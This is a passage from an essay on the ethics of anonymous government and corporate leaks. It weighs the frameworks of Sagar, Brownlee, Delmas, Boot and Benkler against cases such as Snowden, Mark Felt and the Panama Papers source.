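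Sagar therefore sets five conditions, which Aftergood quotes. A leak has to reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety and be as limited as possible. The leaker also has to come forward publicly. *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?*, a summary of one of Sagar's chapters, explains that people need to know who the leaker is to assess whether her view of the wrongdoing is disinterested.

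Motive matters partly because a leaker chooses what to release. Suppose an official who dislikes a rival agency leaks three memos that make it look corrupt and holds back a fourth that explains them. The three memos are genuine but misleading without the fourth. Readers who knew about the rivalry would ask what was missing. Sagar fears that when leakers are anonymous, public opinion becomes the prize in "a battle of leaks and counterleaks".

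He makes an exception for anonymous leaks that reveal gross wrongdoing. His example, according to New Statesman (2013), is Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. The exception is sensible, but the leaker has to decide whether it applies before anyone else can check her judgement.

In *Grey zone*, Appleby (2014) finds Sagar's framework contradictory because Sagar depends on leakers but would give them no legal protection and usually expects them to identify themselves. Sagar concedes that those who still come forward are more likely to be "difficult people", convinced that they are right and bad at compromise. Expecting leakers to identify themselves is meant to help the public detect poor judgement, but it could leave much of the leaking to people with poor judgement.

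Knowing a leaker's name also settles less than Sagar hopes. People know who Snowden is and still disagree about him. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics* reports Sagar's view that Snowden and Manning did the United States great harm. Scheuerman (2015) calls Snowden a thoughtful critic and says American officials were the irresponsible ones. Their disagreement is largely about what the NSA did, and more information about Snowden's character wouldn't resolve it.

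A leaker with mixed motives can also do a lot of good. Mark Felt, a senior FBI official, helped the Washington Post investigate the Watergate scandal and stayed anonymous for over 30 years. President Nixon had passed him over for promotion, and resentment may have influenced him. Readers who knew this in 1972 would have had a reason to check his information more carefully, but Nixon's staff would have been just as guilty.

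### Conscience without punishment

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee thinks Rawls's definition of civil disobedience is too narrow. She defines it as a constrained, conscientious and communicative breach of law that shows opposition to a law or policy and a desire for lasting change. Accepting punishment doesn't prove respect for the law, since protesters may do so for tactical reasons. They may also refuse punishment because it is itself the injustice they oppose. Rawls was writing about a nearly just society, and Brownlee argues that his test can't simply be applied to real ones.

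Brownlee's defence of conscience starts from the difference between the formal rules of a job and the moral responsibilities that justify the job's existence. Rules are general, so they sometimes conflict with those responsibilities. An intelligence agency exists to protect citizens, for example, but its secrecy rules may stop an employee from telling them that it is spying on them illegally. In such conflicts, Brownlee thinks people should usually follow the moral responsibility. But an employee can sincerely misjudge her responsibilities, which weakens this premise.

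Brownlee's account also gives Snowden a stronger defence than it gives an anonymous leaker. She requires an effort at dialogue instead of fair notice, and non-evasiveness, broadly understood, instead of acceptance of punishment. She argues that Snowden met both conditions, largely because he identified himself and explained his reasons. An anonymous leaker can also publish her reasons, but she is plainly trying to evade punishment. Her remaining risk of being caught isn't enough to meet the second condition, since burglars run that risk too.

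The philosopher Candice Delmas defends anonymity directly. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), she calls the leaking of state secrets "political vigilantism". She holds that citizens of a democracy have a moral duty to respect how it allocates power, including the power to decide what is secret. A leaker breaches that duty to challenge how the state uses its power, whereas a spy tries to weaken the state.

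Delmas thinks that such a leak can be justified under three conditions:

- The government is hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate.
- The leaker has tried lawful ways of making the information public, unless they would be useless.
- She takes serious precautions to minimise harm, including choosing the recipients carefully and editing the material.

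A leaker can meet all of these conditions anonymously. Delmas considers anonymity justified because leakers face prison, retaliation and the loss of their careers, and their families suffer too. One of her examples is the activists who burgled an FBI office in 1971, exposed the bureau's spying on dissidents, and hid their identities for about 40 years.

Delmas's argument is weakest on sincerity. When she defends Snowden for avoiding trial, she says that accepting punishment isn't the only way to show commitment, and points to the exile or prison he had brought on himself. A leaker who stays hidden and keeps their job has made no visible sacrifice. Delmas also says that deluded leakers pose almost no risk if they properly satisfy her second and third conditions, but a deluded leaker is likely to misjudge whether those conditions are met.

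### Judging the disclosure instead of the person

If sincerity is hard to establish, it may be better to judge what the leak reveals. Boot argues in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing* that no individual right, such as freedom of expression, can justify disclosing classified files. He instead proposes a legal defence based on the public interest.

He defines the public interest by the role people share as members of the public. A lower speed limit may be bad for someone as a driver but good for the same person as a parent. As a member of the public, however, everyone needs certain conditions, such as safety, human rights and the rule of law, to plan and live their own life. A leak serves the public interest if it does more for these conditions than continued secrecy would.

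The leaker doesn't have to be right about this, but she has to believe it sincerely and on reasonable grounds. She should also leak only as a last resort and limit the harm. If she fails either of the last two requirements, a court could still give her a lighter sentence.

Boot accepts mixed motives, but he would deny the defence to someone who leaked secrets to impress friends and happened to do some good. This condition is hard to apply to anonymous leaks, because nobody can cross-examine an unknown source about what she believed. Judges may also disagree about how to weigh privacy against security, even if they agree that both are in the public interest.

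Eslami (2023), in *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, challenges a premise that Boot shares with Delmas, that whistleblowing is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. Eslami argues that one could just as well presume it right, and that either presumption would be a mistake. On that view, an anonymous leaker bears no special burden of justification before anyone looks at what she released.

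The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler places even less weight on the leaker's state of mind. His paper *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (2014) starts from the premise that security agencies make mistakes like any other large organisation, but secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting them. He compares leaks to an electric fuse that blows when an insider's conscience reaches breaking point.

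Under his proposed defence, a defendant would have to show that the actions she exposed could reasonably be seen as illegal or as a serious failure of the system, that she took reasonable steps to limit the harm, and that she used a channel likely to inform the public. The government could defeat the defence only with clear and convincing evidence of specific, imminent and substantial harm that outweighed the expected benefits. Embarrassment to diplomats would be too vague, but naming people whom the leak endangered would count.

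In 1984 Samuel Morison gave a military magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier, and said he wanted to persuade Americans to spend more on the military. Benkler's proposed legal defence would not cover him even if that was his real motive, because the photographs didn't reveal any American wrongdoing.

One weakness is that Benkler would let later events help prove that a leak was reasonable. If Congress passed a law in response, for example, that would settle the question in the leaker's favour. When she decides to leak, she can't know whether that will happen, and an equally reasonable leak might get no response.

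Benkler also wants leaking to remain a crime, so that people do it only when the wrong seems serious enough to justify the personal risk. This risk deters a leaker much less if she is confident of staying anonymous, and if she does stay anonymous, no court ever tests her claim. His proposal has not become law, and *The Public Interest Defense* reports that even modest reforms focused on the press have failed to win much support in Congress.

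### Snowden and John Doe explain themselves

Snowden gave his name partly to spare his colleagues an investigation. His other reason was close to Sagar's argument. He said in his 2013 video that people who make disclosures outside the democratic process owe the public an explanation of their motives. According to Delmas, the journalists working with Snowden had advised him to remain anonymous. Giving his name probably harmed him less than it appears to have done, because the government was already looking for him.

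The source of the Panama Papers published a manifesto in May 2016 under the pseudonym John Doe. ICIJ's *Panama Papers Source Offers Documents To Governments, Hints At More To Come* (2016) reproduces it in full. Doe never explains the anonymity outright, but the reason is fairly clear from the manifesto's examples, which include Snowden's exile, an American prison sentence for the Swiss bank whistleblower Bradley Birkenfeld, and the trial of Antoine Deltour, who had exposed secret tax deals in Luxembourg. Doe offers to help prosecutors "to the extent that I am able" but says that people who expose unquestionable wrongdoing deserve immunity. Beyond any fear of punishment, Doe denies that it would be legitimate.

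Doe also addresses motive in the manifesto, claiming never to have worked for a government or an intelligence agency and to have had no specific political purpose. Doe needed to address it because, within days of the first stories, Vladimir Putin had blamed American officials for the leak and a scholar at the Brookings Institution had speculated that Russia was behind it. The Süddeutsche Zeitung confirmed that the manifesto came from its source, but readers cannot check what Doe says about past employers, so Sagar's concern about motive still applies.

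His concern about selection is weaker here. Doe gave reporters 11.5 million files and let them decide what to use, so Doe had much less room to mislead them than a leaker with three chosen memos would, although Doe could still have removed some files first. Delmas's main objection doesn't quite fit either, because the secrets belonged to a private law firm and not to a democratic state, though the firm's clients had their own claims to privacy.

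Besides protecting leakers from punishment, anonymity keeps attention on the leak, whereas named whistleblowers often become the story themselves (Martin, 2015). An anonymous insider can also stay in her job and keep collecting evidence.

### What an editor can answer for

Sagar wants editors to assess anonymous leaks and refuse to publish partisan ones. Appleby objects that journalists and publishers have interests of their own. Sagar himself notes that reporters have careers to make and publishers have advertising space to sell.

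If an anonymous leaker releases only a few documents, the public can't tell what she left out, but if she releases everything, she may harm people who did nothing wrong. An editor can solve this problem, which the leaker can't solve alone, by reading or at least searching the whole archive and publishing only what the public needs. The editor can also explain these choices under her own name, and can be criticised, sued or dismissed for them. Boot (2019) holds the press to the public interest as well, since there can be good reasons not to publish even a verified leak.

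Editors find it harder to vouch for the source's motive. The Post's reporters knew who Felt was and could take his possible grudge into account, even though their readers couldn't. The reporters who received the Panama Papers have said they didn't know Doe's identity, so they could vouch for the documents but not for the person. This seems to be enough for records that outsiders can check, because their value depends very little on why someone copied them. Motive matters much more when a source offers an opinion, or a few pages out of context.

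Editors are less accountable for what they refuse to publish than for what they publish. Doe claims that editors at several major news organisations reviewed documents from the Panama Papers, that the organisations decided not to cover them, and that WikiLeaks repeatedly failed to answer its tip line. If every outlet had done the same, the public would never have known about these decisions and could not have criticised them.

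### When a file goes straight to a torrent

The next table applies the tests to an anonymous leak that does expose wrongdoing.

| Test | Released through an editor | Whole archive posted as a torrent |
|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Fails | Fails |
| Sagar | Passes only for gross wrongdoing | Probably fails, because the release is not as limited as possible |
| Brownlee | Doubtful, even if the source explains her reasons | More doubtful, because the release is hardly constrained |
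| Delmas | Can pass | Falls short on minimising harm, though great benefits might outweigh this |
| Boot | Can pass | A lighter sentence at most |
| Benkler | Can pass | Probably fails, unless the wrongdoing is extremely serious |

Delmas, Boot and Benkler object mainly to the torrent's lack of editing, which the uploader wouldn't fix by giving her name. If she signed the archive and waited for the police, she would come much closer to meeting Rawls's test, but the people named in the files would be in just as much danger.

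An anonymous leaker could provide some accountability. If she published a public key with the archive, she could sign later statements with the matching private key, so readers would know they came from the same person. She could explain her choices, answer criticism and perhaps reveal her name years later, as the burglars who stole FBI files did. But she could ignore any question she disliked, and nobody could make her correct a mistake or compensate someone she had harmed. Readers can expose a forgery or criticise the release, but only after the file has spread.

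She could also do some of an editor's work before uploading. Benkler says the choice of outlet matters less if the leaker limits the documents and redacts them properly. A short, carefully redacted file could meet his standard without a newspaper. But readers would have only an anonymous person's word that the pages she left out don't change the story.
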